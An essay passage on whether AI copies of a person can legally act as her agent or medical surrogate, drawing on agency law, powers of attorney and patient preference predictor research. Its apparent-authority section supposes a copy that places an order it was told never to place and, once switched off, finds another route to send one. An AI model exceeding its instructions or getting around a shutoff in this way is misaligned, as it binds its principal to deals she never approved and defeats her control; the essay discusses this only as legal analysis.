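American judges often rely on a summary of agency law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Under that summary, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person (the principal) shows another (the agent) that she agrees to his acting on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees to do so. If Nora asks her friend Sam to sell her car and he says yes, he is her agent. She can tell him to raise the price or to stop, and he doesn't have to resemble her to act for her.

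Suppose Nora has an identical twin who shares her opinions and can reproduce her signature. If the twin signs the papers for the car without asking, Nora has not sold it, and the twin may have committed forgery. Resemblance is not an element of agency, so a closer resemblance cannot make up for a missing element.

An agent has actual authority to do something when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to him, that she wants him to do it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150 over others that charge $100 and $75. That choice is probably within his authority, because the boss called the matter urgent and set no price limit.

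The assistant had to work out what his boss would want, and a faithful copy might be very good at that. But he was filling in the details of a task his boss had given him. If he had mailed a contract that his boss was still considering, because he felt sure his boss would decide to send it, he would have acted without authority, even if he was right about that.

An agent must also follow the principal's lawful instructions even when they are out of character. Suppose Nora has lent her brother money 20 times and now tells Sam, her agent, never to lend him money again. Sam would have to refuse the brother's next request. A copy that imitated the behavior in her records would make the loan, so to serve as her agent it would have to put her instruction ahead of imitating her.

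Consent is a further obstacle. Desai and Riedl hold that software cannot have a consensual relationship with a person. A copy can produce the words Nora would use to accept a job, but it takes on no duty that a court could enforce against it. An emulation with a mind might really be able to agree, but Nora could not agree on its behalf before the scan. When she gives a company her emails so that it can build a copy, she agrees to be copied but does not thereby agree to let the copy act for her.

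### What a power of attorney requires

People who want someone else to manage their money often sign a power of attorney, a document that lets an agent act in their place. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafts model statutes for American states to adopt, and more than half have adopted some version of its *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006).

The principal must be an individual, and she needs the mental capacity to understand what she is granting. She has to sign the document herself or direct another individual to sign it in her presence, so a copy cannot appoint itself by signing as she would. The agent must be a "person", a term that takes in companies, partnerships and other legal entities as well as human beings. Software does not currently qualify. (A photocopy of the signed document, on the other hand, is normally as good as the original.)

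England and Wales have a similar instrument, the lasting power of attorney. The person granting it must be an adult with mental capacity. The attorney must be an adult or, for property and money only, a trust corporation. The power has no effect until a public office registers it.

A power of attorney can be general or limited to one task, such as selling a house. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a general grant does not cover some of the riskiest acts, including making gifts of the principal's property. Suppose Nora has given her daughter $5,000 every Christmas for 15 years. An agent with general authority could not make this year's gift unless the document expressly allowed gifts. Nora's choice would be easy to predict, but the drafters wanted a clear decision from Nora herself before an agent could give her money away.

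Under the older common law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost the capacity to act for herself. Many people most need an agent at that point, so legislatures created the "durable" power of attorney, which continues through incapacity. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act makes every power durable unless the document provides otherwise. Some principals prefer a "springing" power, which begins only when, for example, a doctor certifies that they can no longer manage their affairs. Separate laws govern medical decisions.

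A copy seems well suited to hold a durable power, since it could go on deciding as Nora did before she became ill. While she is well, she can check what her agent does and dismiss him whenever she likes. But a durable power continues after she has lost the capacity to do either, so other people have to watch the agent for her. The NCCUSL act therefore lets relatives and certain others ask a court to review his conduct.

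A power of attorney ends when the principal dies. If Nora's agent pays a bill the next morning without knowing she has died, the payment still binds her estate, but he has no authority left once he learns of her death. Her executor takes over, even if the executor hardly knew her. A company could run a copy of Nora for decades after her death, and the copy might decide exactly as she would have, but no power of attorney would cover its actions.

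Nora could also appoint several agents at once, and each could act alone unless she had ruled that out. The drafters warn in their comments on the act that this gives the principal more people to monitor and makes inconsistent decisions much more likely. Two conversations with one copy would raise the same problem, even though she had appointed only one "agent".

### What an agent owes the principal

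Under Wyoming's version of the Uniform Act, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, an agent who accepts the appointment must act loyally for the principal's benefit, avoid conflicts of interest, take the care that agents ordinarily take in similar circumstances, and keep records of money received and spent. The agent must also follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest.

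Fidelity can help an agent meet the person's expectations, but it can interfere with the agent's other duties, because the law lets people be careless with their own money but doesn't let their agents be careless with it. If Nora often forgets to pay her taxes, only she suffers, but Sam would breach his duty as her agent if he forgot to pay them for her. A copy that reproduced her forgetfulness would be a worse agent than Sam, even though it would be more faithful to how she behaves.

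Record-keeping should be easy for software. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can design AI agents to log everything they do, which few human agents manage. Loyalty is harder, and *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI agents in general, attributes the difficulty to the number of parties that shape a system's behavior. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a third adds its own instructions before the user makes a request. If their wishes conflict, the developer's instructions usually override the user's, partly for safety. The paper concludes that no such system can give one person the undivided loyalty that agency law expects.

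That conclusion is a little strong, since a human lawyer can also refuse some of her clients' instructions without being disloyal. A copy that follows a rule against helping with fraud can still be loyal to Nora. But if the company behind the copy earned a commission when the copy chose a particular insurer, there would be a real conflict of interest.

### Decisions that nobody can hand over

Some acts count only if the person performs them herself. Under the American Law Institute's general rule, if an act cannot be delegated, an agent's performance of it does not count as the principal's.

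England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions for people who cannot make their own, does not let anyone consent on another person's behalf to marriage, a civil partnership, sexual relations or the placing of a child for adoption. It also does not let anyone vote on that person's behalf in elections for public office or in referendums. According to the official explanatory notes, *Excluded decisions*, these decisions can never be made under the act for someone who lacks capacity. Neither an attorney nor the court that oversees attorneys can consent to the adoption placement.

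Other laws do allow stand-ins for some of these acts. British voters can appoint a proxy to cast their ballots, and Montana lets people marry by proxy. But a bride who marries by proxy has already chosen her spouse and authorized the proxy, who only carries out her decision at the ceremony.

Correctly predicting that a person would consent to a marriage or a sexual relationship is no substitute for her consent, because part of the point of these acts is that she herself commits to something. A copy that knew Nora well enough might predict whom she would marry. If it exchanged vows with that man on her behalf, she would still be single, and she would probably be furious even if she had been planning to propose to him.

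### Why the law treats software as a tool

A comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither principals nor agents. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that this is because a person in agency law must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. This requirement excludes dogs but not corporations. The notes to the comment cite one case in which a robber's dog counted as a dangerous weapon and another in which a court held that nobody could sue a dog.

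The comment says that programs are instrumentalities "At present", and Powell thinks the law should now change. The drafters were thinking of simple programs that follow fixed rules, whereas newer systems can plan and respond to events nobody anticipated. Powell argues that the law should recognize such systems as persons, at least for the purposes of agency. But a system that could be an agent would also have to be liable for its mistakes. If it had no assets, a customer who won a lawsuit against it would collect nothing, and the company that built it might avoid liability.

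Powell also describes an indirect route that the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes its operating agreement so that software makes its decisions, and then withdraws, leaving it with no human members. The company would be a legal person even though the software is not. If the method worked, Nora might be able to appoint the company under a power of attorney, because the Uniform Act counts limited liability companies as persons. The method depends on the wording of each state's company law, which a legislature could amend at any time to block it.

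### Contracts that software makes

A copy can bind its user even if the law treats it as a tool. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with an individual. The act calls these programs "electronic agents" but treats them as tools of the people who use them. A federal law from 2000 also protects contracts made by software, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

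If Nora sets up a copy of herself to accept offers for her old furniture, she is bound by its acceptance, just as a vending machine's owner is bound by its sales. She is bound because she set it up to do this, so a program with none of her personality would bind her equally.

Nora may face more risk if her copy is a tool than if it is an agent. Suppose she sends Sam to buy a used car for at most $10,000, and he promises a dealer $18,000 on her behalf. If the dealer has never heard from Nora, she is probably not bound, because Sam exceeded his authority and she did nothing to suggest that he had more. If her copy sends the dealer the same promise, there is no separate agent whose authority the court can examine, because the copy is a program Nora used to send offers. She might argue that the price was a mistake, but the dealer would have a good reply if he did not know about the mistake.

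In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled on a mistake of this kind in a case between the cryptocurrency platform Quoine and the trading firm B2C2. After a fault on the platform, B2C2's program sold Ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine canceled the trades. The court upheld the contracts. Since the programs had no knowledge of their own, it considered what B2C2's programmer knew or believed when he wrote the software, and found that he had not planned to exploit such an error. This test suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It would be harder to apply to a copy built on a language model, because nobody writes its individual answers or knows in advance what they will be.

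Companies are also responsible for the information their software gives people. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after his trip. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument, found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline had to pay because it had put the chatbot on its website, even though the chatbot did not resemble anyone in particular.

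### Who should answer for an AI agent's mistakes?

Legal scholars disagree about how much of agency law to apply to AI agents. Kolt uses it mainly to identify problems. A user often has less information than the system about what it is doing, cannot spell out every limit in advance, and may not notice when it passes work to another system. With human agents, principals manage these problems by paying for good work, watching for bad work and suing over losses. Kolt doubts that these methods will be enough for software that does not respond to money or shame and acts too fast for anyone to follow.

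Principals are generally less liable for the wrongs of agents they do not closely control. Kolt also warns that if courts applied this rule to software, companies could reduce their liability by supervising it less. He would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. An existing rule makes principals liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and he suggests a comparable rule for those who design and deploy AI systems. He also proposes that AI agents should take account of people besides their users, and that developers should make the systems easier to identify and audit.

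Desai and Riedl find these proposals too general for an engineer to implement. They would instead use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and then ask what software can do about each. An AI agent usually acts through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and the company that runs the API decides which requests to accept. A store could refuse any order above the limit a customer had registered. A customer using a human agent would have to rely on the agent's obedience and fear of a lawsuit.

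They also criticize Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals. A dealer who sells a car to Nora's agent needs to know that there is a principal, who she is and whether she can pay. Under agency law, an agent who hides the principal's existence or identity becomes personally bound by the contract, so he has a reason to disclose them. The pair's earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), finds that computer science has given too little attention to loyalty and to these third parties. Disclosure matters even more for a copy, since the dealer may think he is talking to Nora herself.

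*Agents Aren't Agents* proposes that the company providing the system should be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what the system does. Nora could then sue the company, unless its terms of service take that right away. Providers often use such terms to cap their liability or keep disputes out of court.

If the copy overpays for the car, liability under Kolt's approach would depend on whether Nora, the developer or the company running the copy was best placed to prevent it. Desai and Riedl would have the payment system block the purchase. The two approaches are compatible, because a spending limit prevents some losses and a liability rule determines who pays for the rest. Both depend on who controls the system and who can pay, and neither gives the copy more power for being more like Nora.

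### State laws against AI personhood

Some legislatures have moved to rule out Powell's proposal. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in acts that also cover animals and natural features such as rivers. Missouri's House Bill 1462 of 2025 would have gone further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers, but the legislature adjourned without passing it.

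Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, has similar terms. It would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from marrying, owning property, or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would also make people responsible for harm the systems cause. The bill will lapse with the 2025–2026 legislature at the end of December 2026 unless it becomes law first.

As introduced, the Ohio bill did not mention powers of attorney, but its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, raised them when he explained its ban on AI marriage. He worried that an AI "spouse" might gain control over someone's finances or medical care. Expressly banning AI from holding a power of attorney would probably add little. Ohio has adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which requires an agent to be a person, so a law that denies AI personhood already excludes AI. The bill's ban on AI managers could make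 more of a difference, because it seems aimed at arrangements like Bayern's, in which software runs a company that is itself a legal person.

Under these measures, Nora could still use a copy as a tool to send an offer that binds her, but the copy could not hold the power in its own right.

### How a convincing copy can bind its original

Likeness matters to one part of agency law, apparent authority. An actor has apparent authority to bind someone when an outsider reasonably believes the actor is authorized and that belief can be traced to something the supposed principal said or did. The rule protects outsiders, who usually cannot know what a principal has told her agent in private.

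Suppose Jeremy Allaire introduces his copy to one of his personal suppliers with the message "Talk to it as you would to me." He has privately instructed the copy to discuss orders but never place them. It places a $40,000 order anyway, writing in his usual style and referring accurately to his last three deals with the supplier. The supplier could argue that Allaire's message led him to reasonably believe the copy had Allaire's permission. A court that refused to treat software as an agent could still hold Allaire to the order by treating it as his own act, carried out with a tool.

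The copy's fidelity would help the supplier's case, because it gave him less reason to call and check. If the copy had written in a strange style or misremembered the earlier deals, perhaps he should have called. A better copy increases the risk that its original will owe money for something he never approved. But fidelity has this effect only in combination with Allaire's message, because without that message the supplier would have nothing from Allaire on which to base his belief.

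The original would also need the authority to place the order. If the money were Circle's, the supplier would have to trace his belief in the copy's authority to something Circle did, such as making Allaire chief executive. He would then have to show that it was reasonable to think a chief executive could pass this power to software. He might succeed for an order of printer paper, but probably not for the purchase of another company.

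Withdrawing the copy's permission does not immediately remove the risk. Under the American Law Institute's rules, apparent authority lasts as long as the outsider can reasonably believe in it. If Allaire switched off ordering on Monday and told nobody, and the copy found another way to send an order on Tuesday, the supplier could still rely on what he had heard before. Allaire would need to tell him that the arrangement had ended. It would be safer to start every conversation with a clear notice that the copy cannot make commitments.

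### Copies that nobody authorized

If a stranger builds a copy of Nora from her podcast and uses it to order $40,000 of equipment, the copy is impersonating her. Nora normally owes nothing, however perfect the imitation, because she gave the seller no reason to believe the copy acted for her. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The likeness persuaded the employee to pay, but it did not give the criminals the chief financial officer's authority.

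The original can still become liable under a rule called estoppel, which also depends on what she did or failed to do. It applies when someone carelessly causes an outsider to believe that a deal is made on her behalf, or learns of the belief and does not take reasonable steps to correct it. The outsider must also have relied on the belief to his detriment. Suppose the equipment seller emails Nora to thank her for the order, and she realizes that a copy must have placed it but does not reply. If he then pays to have the equipment built, she may have to compensate him.

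She could also decide that she wants the equipment. A person can often adopt, or ratify, an unauthorized act afterward, by saying so or by knowingly keeping the benefit, and the law then treats the act as if she had authorized it from the start. In Sadki's test, the prompt's justification for an email in Karen Watkins's name was that she would approve anyway. If someone had sent the email, Watkins might have ratified it on her return. But ratification takes effect only once the person has agreed, even if everyone was sure that she would.

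## What does medical proxy consent show about accuracy and authority?

Watkins's board could wait for her to come back and decide for herself, but a hospital with an unconscious patient often can't, so someone else, called a surrogate, has to decide for the patient. Under the law in most of the United States, the surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgment. Few other areas of law depend so directly on what a person would have chosen, so if fidelity to a person ever creates authority to decide for them, it should do so in medical proxy consent.

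Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide substituted judgment into two parts. The first is the factual question of what the patient would decide if she were able to. The second is the moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. An accurate copy could help answer the factual question. But neither part determines who gets to decide, which the law settles separately.

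### Three court cases

Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing in 1975 and suffered brain damage that left her permanently unconscious. Her father asked her doctors to turn off her respirator, and they refused. In 1976, New Jersey's highest court held that she had a right to refuse treatment, and it considered what she would decide if she woke briefly and understood her condition. The court thought her past remarks to friends were too weak to show this. It still let her guardian and family use their best judgment about her wishes, without proof that they could predict her choices, as long as her doctors and a hospital committee agreed that she had no reasonable chance of recovery.

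Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a severe intellectual disability and was dying of leukemia. Chemotherapy might have given him some extra months, but it would have caused suffering he couldn't understand. In 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts approved a decision not to treat him, although it accepted that most people would choose treatment. The court asked what Saikewicz would have decided if he were competent and could take his actual incompetence into account. He had never been able to make such a decision, so even a perfect record of his behavior would have contained no earlier choices or considered values for a surrogate to follow.

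Nancy Cruzan lost consciousness permanently after a car crash in 1983, and her parents asked the hospital to remove her feeding tube. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she herself would have wanted this. In 1990, the US Supreme Court upheld the requirement, partly because even loving relatives may not want what the patient would have wanted. Former coworkers then came forward with memories of what she had said, and a Missouri judge found the evidence sufficient. The tube was removed, and she died that December. Her parents had remained her guardians. The coworkers seem to have known something important about her wishes, but this only made them witnesses and gave them no say over her treatment.

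*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the order in which surrogates should now apply the standards. They should follow the wishes the patient expressed while she was competent, ideally in an advance directive, a document that records what treatment she wants. If she expressed none, they should use substituted judgment, based on her values and past choices. If nobody knows her values, or she was never competent, they should act in her best interests, choosing what would benefit her most. England's Mental Capacity Act instead makes best interests the general standard and treats the person's past wishes as one thing to consider.

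A separate order of priority determines who the surrogate is. The patient can appoint someone in advance. If she hasn't, most American states use a list of relatives, typically her spouse first, then her adult children, parents, and siblings. The lists rank people by their relationship to her, not by how well they know her wishes.

### How often are surrogates right?

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes the same researchers' 2006 systematic review of surrogates' accuracy. The review combined 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios. Patients said what treatment they would want in a scenario, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. One scenario asked whether the patient would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped after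 a stroke had left her in a coma from which she would probably never wake up. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than relatives selected from a state's list. Doctors were less accurate than surrogates in several studies. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either, though the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate. The same review found a median agreement of 71%, so later work has not changed the overall finding much.

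Even these figures may flatter surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke, including a drug that dissolves blood clots:

| | Patient would accept the drug | Patient would refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted she would accept | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted she would refuse | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Across all four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but scores corrected for chance agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

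Shalowitz and colleagues made a similar comparison between surrogates and a simple rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, even though the surrogates had often known the patient for decades. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

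Surrogates' own preferences are one source of error. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people tried to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Patients' preferences also change. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), a review found that about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so surrogates' normalized accuracy would be higher than 68%.

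### Why the better guesser doesn't decide

Suppose Nora has a stroke without having left instructions, and her daughter is first on the state's list of people who can decide for her. Years ago, the daughter and a neighbor each guessed Nora's answers to 100 medical questions for fun. The daughter got 68 right and the neighbor got 85. The hospital will still ask the daughter to decide. If the neighbor remembers Nora saying that she would never want a feeding tube, he should tell the daughter, who should take it seriously. If she ignores it, a court might step in. But the neighbor can't sign the consent form, and he couldn't even if he had guessed all 100 answers correctly.

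Substituted judgment is therefore a standard for how the daughter should use authority she already has. If her authority came from accuracy, she would lose it to anyone who knew Nora better.

Accuracy may still matter to who should decide. Lawmakers may have chosen relatives partly because they assumed that relatives would best predict what the patient wanted, and a doctor who needs an urgent decision has no time to test who predicts best. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that letting families decide seemed to respect both families and patients' preferences until researchers measured how accurate families were. Funer and Hempeler cite a 2020 proposal by Hubbard and Greenblum to give an algorithm, if it performed well enough, the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorized surrogate, rather than their families. Rejecting this proposal requires a reason for the family's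 authority that would still hold if an algorithm predicted patients' preferences better than families do.

Appointment is the clearest candidate for the source of a surrogate's authority. If Nora names her daughter as her surrogate, the daughter's authority comes from Nora, who could have chosen someone else or changed her mind while she was well. This explains why an appointed surrogate keeps her authority even though she is no more accurate than an unappointed one, but it doesn't explain the authority of relatives whom nobody appointed.

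Relatives' authority to decide for a patient may rest partly on their relationship with her. A husband or daughter usually cares what happens to her and will live with the result. But this stake in the outcome can't be the whole explanation, because an estranged husband may come before a devoted sister in the legal order of priority, and the law requires relatives to follow the patient's wishes rather than their own.

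Surrogates often appeal to responsibility. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of an algorithm that predicts patients' wishes, if it made surrogates more accurate. But 24 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use it, reasoning that whoever has the responsibility should have the authority. This argument is partly circular, since the law made them responsible by giving them the decision. Accountability still matters, because a doctor can question a surrogate about her reasons and a court can replace her if she acts in bad faith. But accountability seems to explain why we can tolerate her authority better than it explains why she has it.

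The patient may also have wishes about who decides. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of people preferred to leave decisions to their surrogates. The plausible range was 17% to 90%, and the estimate rose to 71% when one unusual study was excluded. Other evidence suggests that many people want their families to decide because they expect their families to guess their wishes correctly. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which only 21.8% still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Howard and colleagues also report that most patients care more about an accurate prediction than about sparing their families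 stress.

Nora might therefore prefer an accurate algorithm to her daughter. If she said so while she was well, there would be a good case for following its predictions. She would have chosen the algorithm for its accuracy, but the case for following it would rest on her choice. She could equally have chosen her daughter, even if her daughter guesses wrong a third of the time.

### From population surveys to a copy of the patient

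The rule on the index card was a first version of what Annette Rid and David Wendler later called the Patient Preference Predictor. They proposed to survey a large number of people about their background and the treatments they would want, then use the results to predict what a particular patient would choose. If 90% of people like her would refuse a ventilator, she probably would too. Funer and Hempeler list three ways in which Rid and Wendler thought a hospital could use such a prediction:

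- It could be one more thing for the doctors and the surrogate to discuss.
- It could be a weak default, which the hospital follows unless the surrogate objects.
- It could be a strong default, which the hospital follows unless there is compelling reason to think that it conflicts with the patient's values.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want doctors to use a predictor of their preferences if a car accident left them unable to decide.

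But a predictor based on groups will be wrong about people who differ from their group. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, an AI copy of the patient. Its builders would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, medical records, social media posts and, ideally, answers to questions about treatment. In their example, a 26-year-old woman has been in a vegetative state for six months, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. Most women like her might refuse further tube feeding, but a copy trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it.

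The best-known working prototype of a patient preference predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), predicts whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. They trained three models, one with demographic facts, one with information that a hospital would probably have on file, and one with more about the person's own preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, so that it was tested on people whose data had not been used in training. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their partners did.

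The prototype made a single yes-or-no prediction and, unlike a copy, could not answer other questions as the person would. Its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of participants wanted resuscitation, but the comparison with partners is fair because both predicted the same people's answers to the same question. Two of the researchers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had argued a year earlier that a digital twin would not respect a patient's autonomy, so they evidently didn't think accuracy settled the matter.

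A language model has done about as well on a different task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 used some of a patient's choices between treatments to predict others, with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, it was right 53% of the time after five sample questions and 64% after ten, and more questions hardly helped. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

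Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, found that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal. They blame the design, which treats a prediction as a substitute for an advance directive and ignores how intensive care decisions develop over time and through conversations with the family.

### Is a copy unnecessary or unhelpful?

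In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a copy of the patient would be no use even if hospitals were ready for it. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralyzed. She left no advance directive.

Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A copy trained on her messages might correctly report that she would refuse life support. But her family wouldn't need the copy, because they would learn more from the message itself. They could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, and fine-tuning discards most of this context.

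If her messages contain nothing about illness, religion or death, the copy will still produce an answer, perhaps in her own style. That answer must come from what the underlying model learned about other people. It may be right, but it is no more personal than the population survey the copy was supposed to improve on, and her family may not realize this. Marchegiani concludes that the copy is unhelpful and may be misleading.

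In Marchegiani's most realistic case, the evidence of Alice's views is mixed. For years, Alice belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often repeated this teaching. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned copy to give the church's answer because that view appears most often in its training data.

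She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search Alice's records for relevant passages and show them to her family and doctors word for word, with the date, the source and a link to the original conversation. It would sort the passages by whether they support or oppose treatment, and leave the decision to the family and doctors. This would expose more of Alice's private life than a copy's answer would, including things other people had told her in confidence.

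The retriever can also mislead. In Marchegiani's sample output, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears as evidence that she might not want life support. But people register because they want to help others after they die, which is weak evidence of when they would want treatment to stop. Choosing and sorting passages involves interpreting them, though her family can at least see the passage and disagree.

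The dilemma is also not clear-cut, because Alice's records might contain no statement about life support but hundreds of small clues about how she felt about pain, risk and depending on other people. No single clue would settle the question, and a family reading them might miss a pattern that a model could detect. Marchegiani counts remarks about risk and values as relevant evidence, but she doesn't show that people would combine them better than a copy. Researchers could test this by giving some surrogates the retrieved passages and others a copy's prediction, then comparing how often each group matched the patient's own answers.

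Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered many earlier critics, some of whom shared Marchegiani's worries, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a month before her article appeared. Some critics had objected that a copy might fall back on what the underlying model learned from other people. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, since builders can change how strongly fine-tuning affects a model, and they think the way to find out is to build one. They also suggest that a copy could cite its evidence, such as an email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to live in the condition of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. Citing evidence would make the copy more useful, but it also moves the proposal closer to Marchegiani's, because if John's family has to find and read the email before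 they can trust the prediction, they are relying mostly on the email.

Their more general reply is that critics compare the copy with an ideal that no surrogate meets. Relatives are often wrong, some patients have no relatives, and decades of campaigns have not persuaded most people to write advance directives. Even an imperfect copy might be better than what these patients have now. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty. But Earp and colleagues also say that a copy with "something like 85% accuracy", a figure from Park's interview study, would be much better than most surrogates. The 85% is normalized accuracy, while the surrogates' 68% is raw agreement. Park's copies scored 69% on raw agreement. The two studies used different questions, so they can't show whether copies or surrogates are more accurate, but they don't suggest a large advantage for the copies.

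Earp and colleagues, the best-known advocates of making AI copies of patients, want use of the copy to be optional, with doctors and families remaining responsible for the decision. They would give the copy advisory weight and leave the power to consent with someone else.

### Is a correct prediction as good as consent?

Suppose a surgeon has known a patient for years and is 99% sure that she will agree to an operation. She is awake in the next room. If he sedates her and operates without asking, he has wronged her and probably committed battery, even if she would have said yes. He needed her consent, and he had only predicted that she would give it.

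Medicine relies on surrogates' predictions because when a patient is unconscious and a decision can't wait, a prediction of what the patient would choose may be the best guide available. The surrogate's role is therefore a poor precedent for letting an AI copy decide for someone who could be asked later, such as an executive on a six-hour flight.

Some critics think that even an accurate prediction of what an unconscious patient would choose can fail to respect the patient's autonomy if it rests on the wrong reasons. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They argue that if 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics, this is strong evidence that he would too. The critics reply that he would have decided based on his own values, not his education or ancestry. An AI copy of him avoids part of this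 objection because it draws on what he wrote. But a stricter version of the objection requires the decision-maker to appreciate his reasons, which a machine may be unable to do.

Earp and colleagues answered in 2024 that nobody holds human surrogates to the stricter standard. If a grandfather has told his family that he would not want treatment in a long coma, they can respect his wish without understanding it. This seems right when he has stated his wish clearly. His reasons matter more when the family has to apply his wish to a new case. Suppose a man refused dialysis five years ago because the clinic was two hours away, and he could now have it at home. A daughter who knows why he refused will see that he might now accept it, while a copy that has learned only that he refuses dialysis will refuse it again.

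The philosopher Marco Annoni makes a deeper objection that would apply even if the copy got the man's reasons right. As Marchegiani explains it, Annoni thinks that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she has decided by her own act, and a preference that others infer from her emails is not such an act. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock drew a similar distinction in their 1989 book on surrogates, which Funer and Hempeler quote. They see an advance directive as an exercise of the patient's authority, much as signing a will disposes of her property rather than predicting who she would like to have it, and not only as very good evidence of what she would choose, which is how people often treat it.

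Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that, while Nora is well, a copy could fill in an advance directive with its predictions for her to correct and sign. If she changes nothing, her signature alters neither the answers nor the copy's accuracy, but only the signed form records her decision for her doctors. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar warning from an Italian ethics committee for intensive care that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

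It is unclear whether surrogates should aim for behavioral fidelity. Suppose a patient badly wanted to live but was so afraid of needles that she always refused intravenous drugs. A faithful copy would refuse them again. Earp and colleagues think the hospital should give her the drugs now that she is unconscious, because substituted judgment should follow her deeper values and not every choice that fear would have led her to make. That is humane, but it means the copy must sometimes depart from what she would have done. Someone has to decide which of her choices were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be determined from her behavior alone.

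### Which version of the patient should the copy match?

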